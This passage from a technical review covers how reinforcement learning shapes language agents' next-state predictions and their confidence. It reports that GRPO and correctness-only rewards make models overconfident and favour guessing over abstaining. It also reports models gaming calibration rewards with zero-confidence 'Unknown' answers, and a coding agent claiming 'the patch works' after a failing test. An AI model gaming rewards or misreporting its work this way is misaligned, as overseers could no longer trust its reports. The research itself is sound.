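| Training | Success, familiar tasks | Success, unfamiliar tasks | Average success | Turns per attempt | Distinct states, one attempt | Distinct states, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 15.6% | 17.7% | 28.0 | 14.8 | 26.7 |
| Prediction only | 33.6% | 31.8% | 32.7% | 24.9 | 13.5 | 26.5 |
| Policy only | 84.6% | 71.9% | 78.3% | 12.6 | 8.1 | 10.3 |
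| Prediction, then policy | 87.0% | 81.8% | 84.4% | 12.4 | 9.7 | 13.9 |

Learning to predict next states before policy training raised average success by 6 points, with most of the gain on unfamiliar tasks. When Xu and colleagues used ordinary next-token training on the recorded transitions, instead of rewarding predictions close in meaning to the actual next state, success fell to 3.5% and rose only to 60.8% after policy training. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) had earlier used such a next-token loss to teach an agent the consequences of its actions, such as the error message that follows an invalid date on a web form.

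Policy training nearly halved the number of states the agent saw in an attempt, partly because the agent finished in fewer than half as many turns. The narrowing is clearer across repeated attempts. Over three attempts, the untrained agent saw 80% more states than in one. The agent given only policy training saw just 27% more, so it was mostly retracing its steps. The agent that had first learned to predict saw 43% more. An agent that keeps to one route collects little evidence about what would happen elsewhere.

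They tested each version's predictions on 512 held-out transitions, recording what they call the entropy of its predictions over the tokens of the true next observation. Prediction training lowered this number, and policy training alone raised it above the starting model's level. The version trained first on prediction and then on policy kept most of the improvement from prediction training. They conclude that policy training alone damages the model's calibration as a predictor, but that a model that has first learned to predict largely keeps what it learned.

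### Confidence or calibration

The description fits two quantities, and whether this conclusion holds depends on which one the number measures. Suppose that 40% of patches like the coding agent's pass their tests, and that we compare a forecast of 40% with one of 90%.

| Forecast of "passed" | Entropy of the forecast | Average loss on the actual reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 1.42 |

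Entropy in the strict sense depends only on the forecast, so it falls as the model becomes more certain, even of something false. The average loss also depends on what happened, and the false certainty more than doubles it.

If Xu and colleagues measured strict entropy, prediction training should lower it even if the model learns nothing, because a reward for correct answers produces overconfidence. If they measured the loss on the true tokens, the result does reflect how well the model predicts. But it doesn't isolate calibration, because the loss also depends on how well the model tells situations apart.

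The test prompt also told the model to write the next observation without reasoning first. Policy training had taught it to reason and then choose an action, so part of the rise after policy training may be due to the unfamiliar format.

Another experiment in the same game supports the more worrying reading. In *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured a 1.5-billion-parameter model's perplexity on the actual next observation in 256 unseen cases. GRPO raised it from 1.81 to 1.98. The model also had to pick the real outcome from eight candidates, where the other seven came from taking different actions in the same state. Accuracy fell from 28% to 22%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. The drop is only about 16 cases and might be partly chance, but both measures got worse.

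Outcome training does not always damage next-state prediction. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on 2,168 terminal sessions recorded from a stronger agent, and measured their loss on the terminal's actual output. GRPO made the models better at completing tasks but barely changed this loss. The environment differs from those above, and so does the test, because the models predicted each terminal reply at its usual place in the transcript rather than in answer to a special prompt.

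Averaging the loss over all terminal output could also hide the most important change. Suppose one token in a thousand reveals whether a patch passed, and training moves the predicted probability of a pass from a correct 0.4 to 0.83. The average loss would rise by only about 0.0005, against a total near 0.3. These experiments can show a general loss of accuracy, but none of them measured whether the forecasts shifted toward success in particular.

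Reinforcement learning can also improve predictions when it rewards them directly. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), training a model with reinforcement learning to predict environments raised the accuracy of its explicit forecasts during terminal tasks from 69.9% to 78.3%. Accuracy was measured only on turns where the model wrote a forecast, so part of the gain could come from a change in when it wrote them.

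### What the weight changes suggest

Xu and colleagues also examined how a network could hold both skills. Each layer of a network multiplies an input vector by a matrix of weights to produce an output vector. Any change to the matrix can be written as a sum of pieces, each of which responds to one pattern in the input and adds one pattern to the output. For example, a piece learned from prediction might respond to signs of an unclosed file by adding a pattern that later layers use to predict an error, while a piece learned from acting might respond to the same signs by adding a pattern that leads the agent to close the file.

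Two controls strengthen the finding that the two kinds of training use similar input patterns but mostly different output patterns. The first kept only the part of the policy's change that lay in the prediction update's 500 leading output directions. Success on familiar tasks was 60.4%, compared with 50.3% for 500 random directions, so the prediction update's directions contained only slightly more of what the policy needed. The second removed the prediction update's 500 leading output directions from the change in the agent that had no prediction training. Its success barely changed (84.6% before and 84.9% after), so the separation does not depend on learning to predict first.

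The order of training did matter on the input side. Removing the prediction update's 500 leading input directions from the policy-only agent's change cut its success from 84.6% to 65.9%. The same removal did not hurt the agent trained in sequence, whose success rose from 87.0% to 89.6%. That agent had apparently learned other ways to get the same information.

Separate output directions would let the two skills coexist. Let u be an output direction that prediction training uses, x the layer's input, and P the change in the layer's weights from policy training. This change adds uᵀPx to the layer's output along u. If Px is always at right angles to u, the added term is zero for every x. Later layers that use the output along u then receive the same signal as before, even though the policy has learned to respond to the same input.

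But this protection is only partial. Policy training also changes earlier layers, so x itself may differ, and later layers can combine the two signals in new ways. The policy-only agent's next-state measure got worse even though the change from its training also avoided the prediction update's output directions. A likely reason is that prediction training adds knowledge in those directions, while what the starting model already knew may lie in others. That would explain why policy training preserved most of the gains from the prediction stage but worsened the predictions of a model that had skipped that stage.

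The pattern is also less clear outside ALFWorld. Xu and colleagues ran part of the analysis on an 8-billion-parameter model in τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Keeping only the leading output direction of the prediction update left success at 34.0%, near the starting model's 33.7%, while removing that direction gave 40.3%. The difference has the same sign as in ALFWorld, but policy training alone had raised success only to 39.3%, so there was little effect to detect.

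If the two changes barely interfere, a developer might be able to train them separately and add them together afterwards. Xu and colleagues tried this by merging the prediction-only model with a policy-trained model. The simplest method keeps the largest 40% of each model's weight changes, resolves sign conflicts, and averages what remains. A refinement first expresses both models' weight changes in a shared set of directions.

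| Policy model in the merge | Before merging | Simple merge | Shared output directions | Shared input directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, policy only | 78.3% | 78.8% | 81.2% | 83.2% |
| ALFWorld, prediction then policy | 84.4% | 84.8% | 86.3% | 85.9% |
| τ²-Bench, policy only | 39.3% | not run | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| τ²-Bench, prediction then policy | 45.0% | not run | 38.0% | 39.3% |

Sharing input directions helped the policy-only model in ALFWorld, consistent with the analysis, but merging made the best agent clearly worse in τ²-Bench. These results are success rates, so they do not show whether the merged models predict better.

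### Adding a prediction loss during policy training

A more direct repair is to stop leaving the environment's replies out of the loss. The replies are already in the transcript, and the network already computes a probability for each of their tokens. ECHO, the method of Shrivastava and colleagues, adds the ordinary prediction loss on those tokens to the GRPO loss on the agent's own tokens:

L = L_GRPO(action tokens) + λ L_env

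L_env = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | all earlier tokens)

The sum covers terminal output tokens but excludes warnings about badly formatted commands, which the model memorized within about 60 training steps. N is the total number of observation tokens. Under ECHO, the model learns what its commands do from the error messages, even when every attempt in a group fails. This matters because often fewer than 15% of attempts succeeded in the 8-billion-parameter setting.

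After 500 steps with λ at 0.05, the 8-billion-parameter model's loss on terminal output fell from 0.29 to 0.07 on tasks like those in training, and from 0.46 to 0.32 on one of the less familiar sets. The test sessions came from another agent, so the model had not simply memorized its own habits. ECHO raised the model's success rate on TerminalBench-2.0 from 2.7% with GRPO alone to 5.2%, and the 14-billion-parameter model's from 5.2% to 10.8%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the smaller model's gain could be chance, while the larger model's is less likely to be. The smaller model improved more clearly on held-out tasks from the training set, from 54.9% to 63.7%.

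A further experiment trained an ECHO model for 100 more steps on prediction alone, with the reward switched off. At the best point in training, success on a set of Python tasks had risen by 10 points, but success on another set of terminal tasks was 3.9 points lower. The loss included no action tokens, so training the model's forecasts had changed its actions. This is an example of the spillover between forecasts and actions that the theory describes.

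The weight λ worked well at values between 0.01 and 0.05. At 0.2, training sometimes collapsed, and the agent took useless actions whose output was easy to predict. Besides reward distorting predictions, a prediction loss can distort the policy, because the agent's actions determine what it has to predict.

PaW, the method of Lu and colleagues, deals with another difficulty: much of what an environment returns is noise. A shopping page contains random product codes that no amount of understanding would let an agent predict, and under the usual loss these improbable tokens pull hardest on the weights. PaW changes the loss in three places. It keeps only the 75% of steps where the agent was least certain what to do. It replaces the loss for each token, −log p, with a clipped version:

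token loss = 1 − p if p ≤ 0.2, and 0 if p > 0.2

And it sets the weight of the prediction loss separately for each group of attempts at a task:

L = L_RL + λ_g L_pred, with λ_g = max(0, 1 − average reward of the group / maximum reward)

If the model gives a token probability p, the size of the gradient on that token's score is 1 − p under the usual loss and p(1 − p) under the new one. For a product code with a probability of one in a million, the gradient is almost 1 under the usual loss and almost 0 under the new one. Of the 1,000 lowest-probability tokens checked, 81% were surface details such as product codes, and only 0.2% mattered to the task.

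Adding PaW to GRPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success from 70.0% to 77.9% in ALFWorld and from 60.6% to 68.6% in the WebShop shopping environment. It also reversed the damage to prediction, bringing perplexity to 1.38 and accuracy on the eight-way choice to 42%, both better than before any training. The largest gain, from 4.0% to 62.2% in WebShop, was for a Llama model that had almost never earned a reward under GRPO alone.

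With the usual loss put back, PaW's success fell to 68.5% and 57.2%, below GRPO alone. PaW's weight on the loss can be as high as 1, twenty times the value in ECHO, which may explain the drop more than the form of the loss does. ECHO also uses the usual loss, so the two results would otherwise seem to conflict. Xu and colleagues also added an ECHO-style loss to the policy stage of their sequence. Success rose on familiar tasks and fell on unfamiliar ones, and the average rose only from 84.4% to 85.0%.

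Higher success is weak evidence of better beliefs. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) trained agents to predict either the true next observation or a mismatched one. In ALFWorld, the mismatch lowered prediction accuracy by 29.8% but success on the first attempt by only 2.75%. True observations mattered more in a similar control in PaW, where shuffling which observation followed which action reduced success from 77.9% to 72.2%, removing most of the gain over GRPO. Even in PaW, perplexity and accuracy are better evidence about the model's beliefs than its success rate is.

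### Predicting only what matters to the policy

Other designs are more selective about what the model predicts. *Model What Matters* (Ran, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides each observation into sentences or blocks of a web page. It scores each piece by how probable it makes the response the agent went on to give, and trains the model to predict only pieces that score well above the average for that observation. Pieces the model already predicts confidently get less weight. On questions that require several searches, a 1.7-billion-parameter model answered 18.9% correctly with GRPO, 17.7% with ECHO and 22.1% with this method. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and replaces the next observation with a target written to provide the information the policy needs before it acts, using evidence from many recorded attempts.

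This kind of selection makes sense if the aim is a better policy, but it is a flawed way to protect beliefs because the policy helps decide which facts the model learns. Suppose the coding agent reads a log that contains the line "1 test failed" and still writes "the patch works." The line makes that response less probable, so the line would score badly, and the method of Ran and colleagues would tend to drop it from the prediction targets. The agent would then not learn to expect the evidence it ignored.

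PaW's prediction loss also depends on reward, through the weight λ_g. If the agent completes 90% of one kind of task and 10% of another, equally common kind, the weights are 0.1 and 0.9 respectively, so successes make up 18% of the weighted examples instead of 50%. If the model can't tell the two kinds apart, its training data make success look rarer than it is.

### Counterbalance, not isolation

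ECHO has neither of these problems, since it trains on all the terminal's output with the same weight and uses a proper scoring rule. But its two losses still act on the same weights, so the prediction loss only pushes back against the reward. Suppose the true chance of "passed" is 0.4 and the model's forecast is q. The prediction loss lowers the forecast's log-odds by λ(q − 0.4) per step, in units of the step size. If spillover from a rewarded report raises them by s per step, the two cancel when

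q = 0.4 + s/λ

With λ at 0.05 and s at 0.01, the forecast settles at 0.6. A larger λ would bring it closer to the truth, but reducing the error to 0.05 would require a λ of 0.2, and ECHO's training sometimes collapsed at that value. The value of s is invented, but in general some error remains as long as the reward keeps pushing the forecast. Once it stops, for example because every attempt in a group earns the same reward, the prediction loss can remove the remaining error.

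PaW's clipped loss gives less protection in this example. If "passed" and "failed" are the only possible replies, any forecast between 0.2 and 0.8 gives both a probability above 0.2, so the loss is zero either way. Reward could move the forecast from 0.4 to 0.79 without increasing this loss. Clipping means the model doesn't have to memorize product codes, but it also removes the incentive to get a moderately uncertain forecast right.

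Keeping reward updates away from a model's forecasts requires separate weights. *ObsSpec* (2026) trains two models on the same attempts, with rewards updating only the policy and actual observations updating only the world model. Reward can then affect the world model only by changing which situations the policy visits. But the policy still has its own forecasts, so a developer who wants forecasts that were not trained on reward must get them from the world model.

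All of these prediction losses also apply only when the agent receives a reply. The terminal's output can correct the coding agent's forecast if the agent runs the tests. But if it skips them and ends with "the patch works," the transcript stops there and never includes the hidden tests that determine the reward. ECHO and PaW therefore don't directly correct the agent's last judgment of its patch.

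## Training experiments: confidence when only correctness is rewarded

If an agent gets no feedback from its environment on an answer, its final judgment of that answer depends on how the reward has changed its confidence. OpenAI published an early measurement in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It tested the pretrained and post-trained versions of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, and took the probability each version assigned to the letters A, B, C and D as its confidence. The pretrained version's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007, which is almost perfect, while the post-trained version's was 0.074, about ten times as high. The model had probably not lost knowledge, because the two versions scored equally well on average on multiple-choice questions from a separate set of exams.

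These figures are for GPT-4, which is now several generations old. OpenAI trained it with RLHF, so its reward did not depend on correctness alone. The result shows that post-training can damage calibration while leaving knowledge largely intact, but it doesn't show which part of post-training caused the damage.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose the coding agent must name the function that causes a bug, and its best candidate has a 10% chance of being right. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, guessing earns 0.1 on average and "I don't know" earns 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the correct answer.

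The argument is about benchmarks, whose scores developers use to choose data, methods and models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks in the paper's survey give no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's software patch passes a set of tests. The published version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

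In another experiment, four frontier models answered every question twice and abstained if they judged their two answers inconsistent. This simple precaution reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who ranks models by accuracy would reject it.

The argument applies more directly in RLVR, because the score is the reward. In a GRPO group of eight attempts with four abstentions, three wrong guesses and one right guess, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The right guess gets an advantage of about +2.6, while the wrong guesses and abstentions all get −0.38. If all four guesses are wrong, every advantage is zero. Since an abstention always earns the lowest possible reward, its advantage can never be positive.

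A penalty for errors changes this. Let a wrong answer cost λ. If the model's answer is right with probability p, answering earns on average

p − λ(1 − p)

and abstaining still earns 0. Answering therefore pays only when

p > λ/(1 + λ)

Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 put this threshold at 50%, 75% and 90%. With a penalty of 3, the 10% guess would lose 2.6 points on average. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty for mistakes and abstain when the penalty is high.

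C. K. Chow published a rule equivalent to this threshold in 1970, for automatic recognition systems. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a version in which a mistake has a loss of 1, rejecting a case has a loss of c, and the system should answer only if its most likely answer has a probability above 1 − c. The two rules agree because abstaining scores 1 point less than a correct answer, and an error scores 1 + λ points less. Dividing both losses by 1 + λ makes the loss for an error 1 and the loss for abstaining c = 1/(1 + λ), so 1 − c is λ/(1 + λ).

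An error penalty teaches a model only whether its confidence is above or below the threshold. With c at 0.2, a system that follows Chow's rule behaves the same at 88% confidence as at 96%. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show how to make the reward depend on the exact confidence. The model states its confidence, and its reward is a weighted sum of what it would earn by acting on that confidence at every possible threshold. They prove that this sum is a proper scoring rule if every threshold has a positive weight. For example, giving threshold t a weight of 2(1 − t) produces the reward used in the training method RLCR, which is correctness (1 or 0) minus the Brier score.

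A model can guess without its beliefs becoming false. It can give an answer to which it assigns a 10% chance of being correct and still report 10% confidence when asked. Right-or-wrong grading removes the admission of doubt from the answer, so at this stage it distorts what the model reports.

### How GRPO distorts an honest score

The training algorithm can undo the effect of a reward that favors honest probabilities. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to forecast yes-or-no events whose outcomes involve chance. The model stated a probability, and its reward, a proper scoring rule, was the logarithm of the probability it had given to the actual outcome.

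The experiments compared GRPO with two older algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network to estimate the expected reward and subtracts that estimate. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the average reward of the other attempts in the group. Unlike GRPO, neither divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The experiments also tested GRPO without that division.

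The first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of "yes." The model was only a table of adjustable scores for the 99 forecasts from 1% to 99%. In the second, Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, forecast whether suppressing a particular gene in real laboratory experiments would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity in cells. It was tested on suppressed genes that were absent from the training data. Forecasts were scored on both ECE and AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen "no" case. An AUROC of 0.5 means the forecasts do not separate the two at all.

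| Algorithm | ECE, artificial data | AUROC, artificial data | ECE, gene experiments | AUROC, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

On the artificial data, the model trained with GRPO forecast 99% for every category with a true rate above one half and 1% for every category below it. If the true rates are spread evenly, those above one half average 75%, so a forecast of 99% is too high by 0.24 on average. This matches the measured expected calibration error (ECE).

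Accuracy did not reveal the problem. When any forecast above 50% counted as a "yes," all four methods were right about 75% of the time on the artificial data and 67–68% on the gene experiments. The lower AUROC shows that the overconfident models were also worse at distinguishing more likely outcomes from less likely ones. If a model forecasts 99% both for a category with a true rate of 55% and for one with a true rate of 95%, rescaling its forecasts cannot separate the two, although the model may still represent the difference internally.

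Bereket and Leskovec ruled out clipping as the cause, since even very tight clipping barely changed the results on artificial data. In the gene experiments, they tested the other methods using the version with the best validation reward. They took the GRPO model from the same training step, although its validation reward had started falling early, because they wanted to see where its forecasts ended up. This choice makes GRPO look worse, since stopping sooner would probably have given a less extreme model. But the falling reward shows that GRPO was moving the model away from the goal it was supposed to optimize.

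### Why the division causes overconfidence

All the forecasts in a group concern the same event, so their rewards all depend on the same yes-or-no outcome. Suppose the coding agent's patch is of a kind that works 70% of the time. Half the forecasts are 70%, which is correct, and half are 80%.

| Outcome | Chance | Reward for "70%" | Reward for "80%" | Advantage of "80%", no division | Advantage of "80%", with division |
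|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patch works | 0.7 | −0.357 | −0.223 | +0.067 | +1 |
| The patch fails | 0.3 | −1.204 | −1.609 | −0.203 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.611 | −0.639 | −0.014 | +0.4 |

Compared with the honest forecast of 70%, a forecast of 80% loses about three times as much score when the patch fails as it gains when the patch works, so the honest forecast scores better on average. Dividing by the standard deviation turns the size of both the gain and the loss into 1, so only how often each forecast does better matters. The 80% forecast does better whenever the patch works, which is 70% of the time, so GRPO makes that forecast more likely. For the same reason, GRPO would favor 90% in a group split between 80% and 90%.

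Bereket and Leskovec derive a general formula. Let r₁(s) be the reward for forecasting s when the event happens and r₀(s) the reward when it does not. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average rewards over the model's forecasts in those two cases, and σ₁ and σ₀ the standard deviations within a group. If the true chance is p and the group is large, the average advantage under GRPO is approximately

A(s) ≈ p [r₁(s) − μ₁]/σ₁ + (1 − p) [r₀(s) − μ₀]/σ₀

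Without σ₁ and σ₀, this is the true advantage. With them, GRPO behaves as if the odds of the event were

p/(1 − p) × σ₀/σ₁

If the forecasts cluster closely around some value m, the ratio σ₀/σ₁ is about m/(1 − m), because near m, ln(1 − s) changes at a rate of 1/(1 − m) and ln s at a rate of 1/m. If the forecasts cluster at a true chance of 70%, the odds are 2.33. GRPO multiplies these odds by another 2.33, so the forecast it favors most is 84%. Once the forecasts cluster at 84%, it favors 93%, then 97%, and so on up to the highest forecast allowed. For events with a true chance below one half, the favored forecast falls in the same way to the lowest allowed.

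The Brier score gives the same ratio, and Bereket and Leskovec found the same pattern of bias with it in simulations, so switching to another proper scoring rule is unlikely to solve the problem. Removing the division solves it. The average advantage in a group of G forecasts is then (G − 1)/G times its true value. In the groups of four used for the gene experiments, advantages are a quarter too small on average, but their direction is correct.

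The bias depends on all attempts in a group sharing one uncertain outcome. If each attempt writes its own patch and then rates it, the same group contains working and broken patches, and their advantages are all divided by the same number. In a large group, this division does not favor high confidence over low. It also does not explain why a plain correctness reward makes a model's answers more extreme, since dividing every advantage in a group by the same positive number leaves the better answers ahead.

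### A correctness reward without the division

Tan and colleagues in effect ran the reverse test. They kept the correctness reward but left out the division. They trained three models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters to answer mathematics and reading questions and state their confidence in each answer. One reward gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the stated confidence. Other rewards also scored the confidence.

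The models trained on correctness alone were generally the most overconfident, with average confidence well above their accuracy. On a set of mathematics problems, a model whose reward included the Brier score was well calibrated. The main exception to the overall pattern was one model on a harder mathematics set, where badly formatted answers distorted its accuracy. A correctness reward can therefore leave a model overconfident even without GRPO's division.

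This does not prove that the reward pushed stated confidence upward. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, a correctness reward is the same whether the model says "60%" or "99%". The stated number therefore depends on the model's habits from before training and on side effects of other updates. Comparing trained models with each other shows that a correctness reward fails to fix overconfidence, but it does not show how much overconfidence the reward adds. To fix it, developers have to make the reward or the update depend on confidence, as RLCR and another method, DCPO, do.

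### Why reasoning models state confidence better

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models were usually better calibrated than ordinary chat models from the same families. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering, often with rewards for correct answers, so the result is evidence that such rewards don't always ruin stated confidence. The paper compared six reasoning models with their chat counterparts on six sets of 1,000 questions. Each model answered, assessed its answer, and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain." In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model was better on every measure of calibration.

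Comparing models from one family helps show whether reinforcement learning was responsible. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen by training a Qwen model to imitate text written by its reasoning model R1, without a reinforcement learning stage. Skywork then trained R1-Distill-Qwen further with reinforcement learning to make OR1-Preview. The two datasets below, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, consist of factual questions on which reasoning improves accuracy only slightly.

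| Model | How it differs | ECE, TriviaQA | Brier, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | Brier, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Ordinary chat model | 0.129 | 0.176 | 0.297 | 0.303 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | Imitates R1's reasoning | 0.042 | 0.157 | 0.195 | 0.241 |
| OR1-Preview | Further reinforcement learning | 0.052 | 0.150 | 0.219 | 0.247 |

The model trained only to imitate R1 already showed nearly all the improvement. Further reinforcement learning changed little, with slightly worse ECE on both sets and mixed Brier scores. But R1 itself was trained with reinforcement learning, which may have produced the habits that the other model copied.

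The models' calibration appears to depend most on how they reason. Yoon and colleagues used another model to edit R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning, removing the places where it considered alternatives or backtracked. When the model had only the edited reasoning to go on, its ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.161, slightly worse than with no reasoning at all (0.150). Accuracy hardly changed. Removing only the model's explicit assessments of its own confidence raised ECE to just 0.063. So reasoning improved the model's calibration mainly because the model considered alternatives and backtracked, and less because it assessed its own confidence.

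Ordinary chat models also became better calibrated when the prompt included three examples of this kind of reasoning. On TriviaQA, GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's fell from 0.135 to 0.091. Their weights had not changed, so reinforcement learning cannot explain the difference. It may still help indirectly, because rewarding correct answers on hard problems encourages a model to check alternatives, and finding a plausible one gives it a reason to lower its confidence.

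Forcing the reasoning models to think longer did not reliably improve their calibration, and they still rarely gave a confidence below 55%. The comparison was with post-trained chat models, so it does not show that reasoning models are better calibrated than the base models they came from.

### Reward, algorithm and measurement

GRPO's division cannot explain GPT-4's loss of calibration, because OpenAI's plot labels the post-trained model "ppo," and PPO does not normalize rewards within a group. Nakkiran and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, using three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and a version trained to imitate example answers were both better calibrated than a third version, which was trained by imitation and then by direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, not GRPO's groups. They attribute the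 difference in calibration to the loss function, which is a proper scoring rule in pretraining and imitation but not in DPO.

Rewarding only correctness is the most likely cause of overconfidence in a model's answer probabilities. In theory, even an accurate correctness reward has this effect, because it pushes a calibrated probability further from one half. The reward also encourages models to guess instead of abstaining. For confidence that the model states separately, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that the reward does not correct errors in that confidence.

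Some loss of base-model calibration is desirable, though. As *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out, a calibrated base model has to make some errors. If it doesn't know someone's birthday, it spreads its probability over many dates and usually produces a wrong one. A model that says "I don't know" departs from the distribution of its training text but is more reliable.

The algorithm contributes to overconfidence in fewer situations than the reward does, and its effect is easier to remove. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of responses. When all the responses in a group predict the same uncertain event, this division can produce extreme forecasts even under a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. In Bereket and Leskovec's experiments, removing the division restored calibration without reducing accuracy.

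Part of the apparent damage comes from how researchers prompt the model. Changing only the prompt cut GLM-4's ECE by a factor of five, so if the prompts differ before and after training, researchers can mistake the effect of the prompt for an effect of training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies had tested instruction-tuned models only in the chat format. Such models often begin with a word like "Sure," and the probability of that first word has little to do with whether the answer is right.

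Instruction-tuned models are also significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026). The evidence for the answer is the same in both cases, so at least one of the two confidence levels must be wrong. A coding agent might therefore report less confidence in its own patch if a user presented it as someone else's work, even though the agent's weights hadn't changed.

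## Training experiments: rewarding calibrated confidence

A correctness reward ignores the confidence a model states, so it cannot correct that confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that it depends on both. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model reasons, gives an answer, and then writes a confidence q between 0 and 1. With y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is correctness minus the squared error of q:

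R = y − (q − y)²

Suppose the coding agent's patch has a 60% chance of working.

| Stated confidence | Reward if the patch works | Reward if it fails | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

A plain correctness reward would average 0.6 in every row. Under RLCR, the agent loses almost half its reward by claiming certainty.

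Because y² equals y, the reward simplifies to 2qy − q², as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows. If the true chance of being right is p, the average reward is therefore

2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

This contains both parts of the theorem that Damani and colleagues prove. For any given answer, the best confidence to state is p. A model that states p has an expected reward of p², so the answer most likely to be right has the highest expected reward. A patch with a 60% chance of being right yields 0.36 and one with a 70% chance yields 0.49, so an agent choosing between them gains no reward by trading accuracy for calibration.

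### Rewards that a model can game

The second part of the theorem does not hold for every proper scoring rule. A model can avoid any calibration penalty by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Under RLCR this earns 0, and an honest attempt never averages less than that. With the logarithmic score, a right answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q). An honest answer at 60% confidence then averages −0.07, so the agent does better by submitting a patch that is sure to fail and stating 0% confidence. A large enough bonus for correctness always outweighs a bounded penalty such as the Brier score, but no finite bonus outweighs the logarithmic penalty in every case, because that penalty has no upper limit.

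Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards resist the trick. Let a right answer stated with confidence c earn f(c), and a wrong one g(c). A model cannot gain by gaming the pair if there is a function h, never positive, such that

f′(c) = (c − 1)h(c) and g′(c) = c h(c)

and if, at the lowest confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. The two equations make honesty optimal, because they make the slope of the average reward, p f′(c) + (1 − p) g′(c), zero at c = p. They also make the gap f − g grow with confidence, at a rate of −h. A right answer that earns at least as much as a wrong one at zero confidence therefore does so at every confidence. The slope of an honest model's average reward, as p rises, is exactly this gap, so a better chance of being right never pays less.

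For RLCR, h is −2, and right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence, so the reward only just meets the last condition. If a developer doubles the squared-error penalty, an honest model's average reward becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. The trick then earns more than honesty on every question the model would probably get wrong.

Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with each kind of reward. The table gives its accuracy on questions that require combining several source paragraphs, some of which they had removed.

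| Reward | Right answer earns | Wrong answer earns | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Squared error doubled | 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic | 1 + ln c | ln(1 − c) | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared error alone | −(1 − c)² | −c² | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

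By the end of training, models that gamed the reward could answer "Unknown" with zero confidence, which is perfectly calibrated but useless. Doubling the penalty reduced the model's accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, where this trick works more often. When the reward included no bonus for correctness, the model stopped trying to answer correctly.

Models do not always game a reward that can be gamed. The doubled penalty barely changed accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but drove it almost to zero on another. Even a sound reward can lower accuracy. One of the schemes that satisfied all the conditions cut it from 53% to 33% on the easier problems in the second set.

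### RLCR against ordinary training

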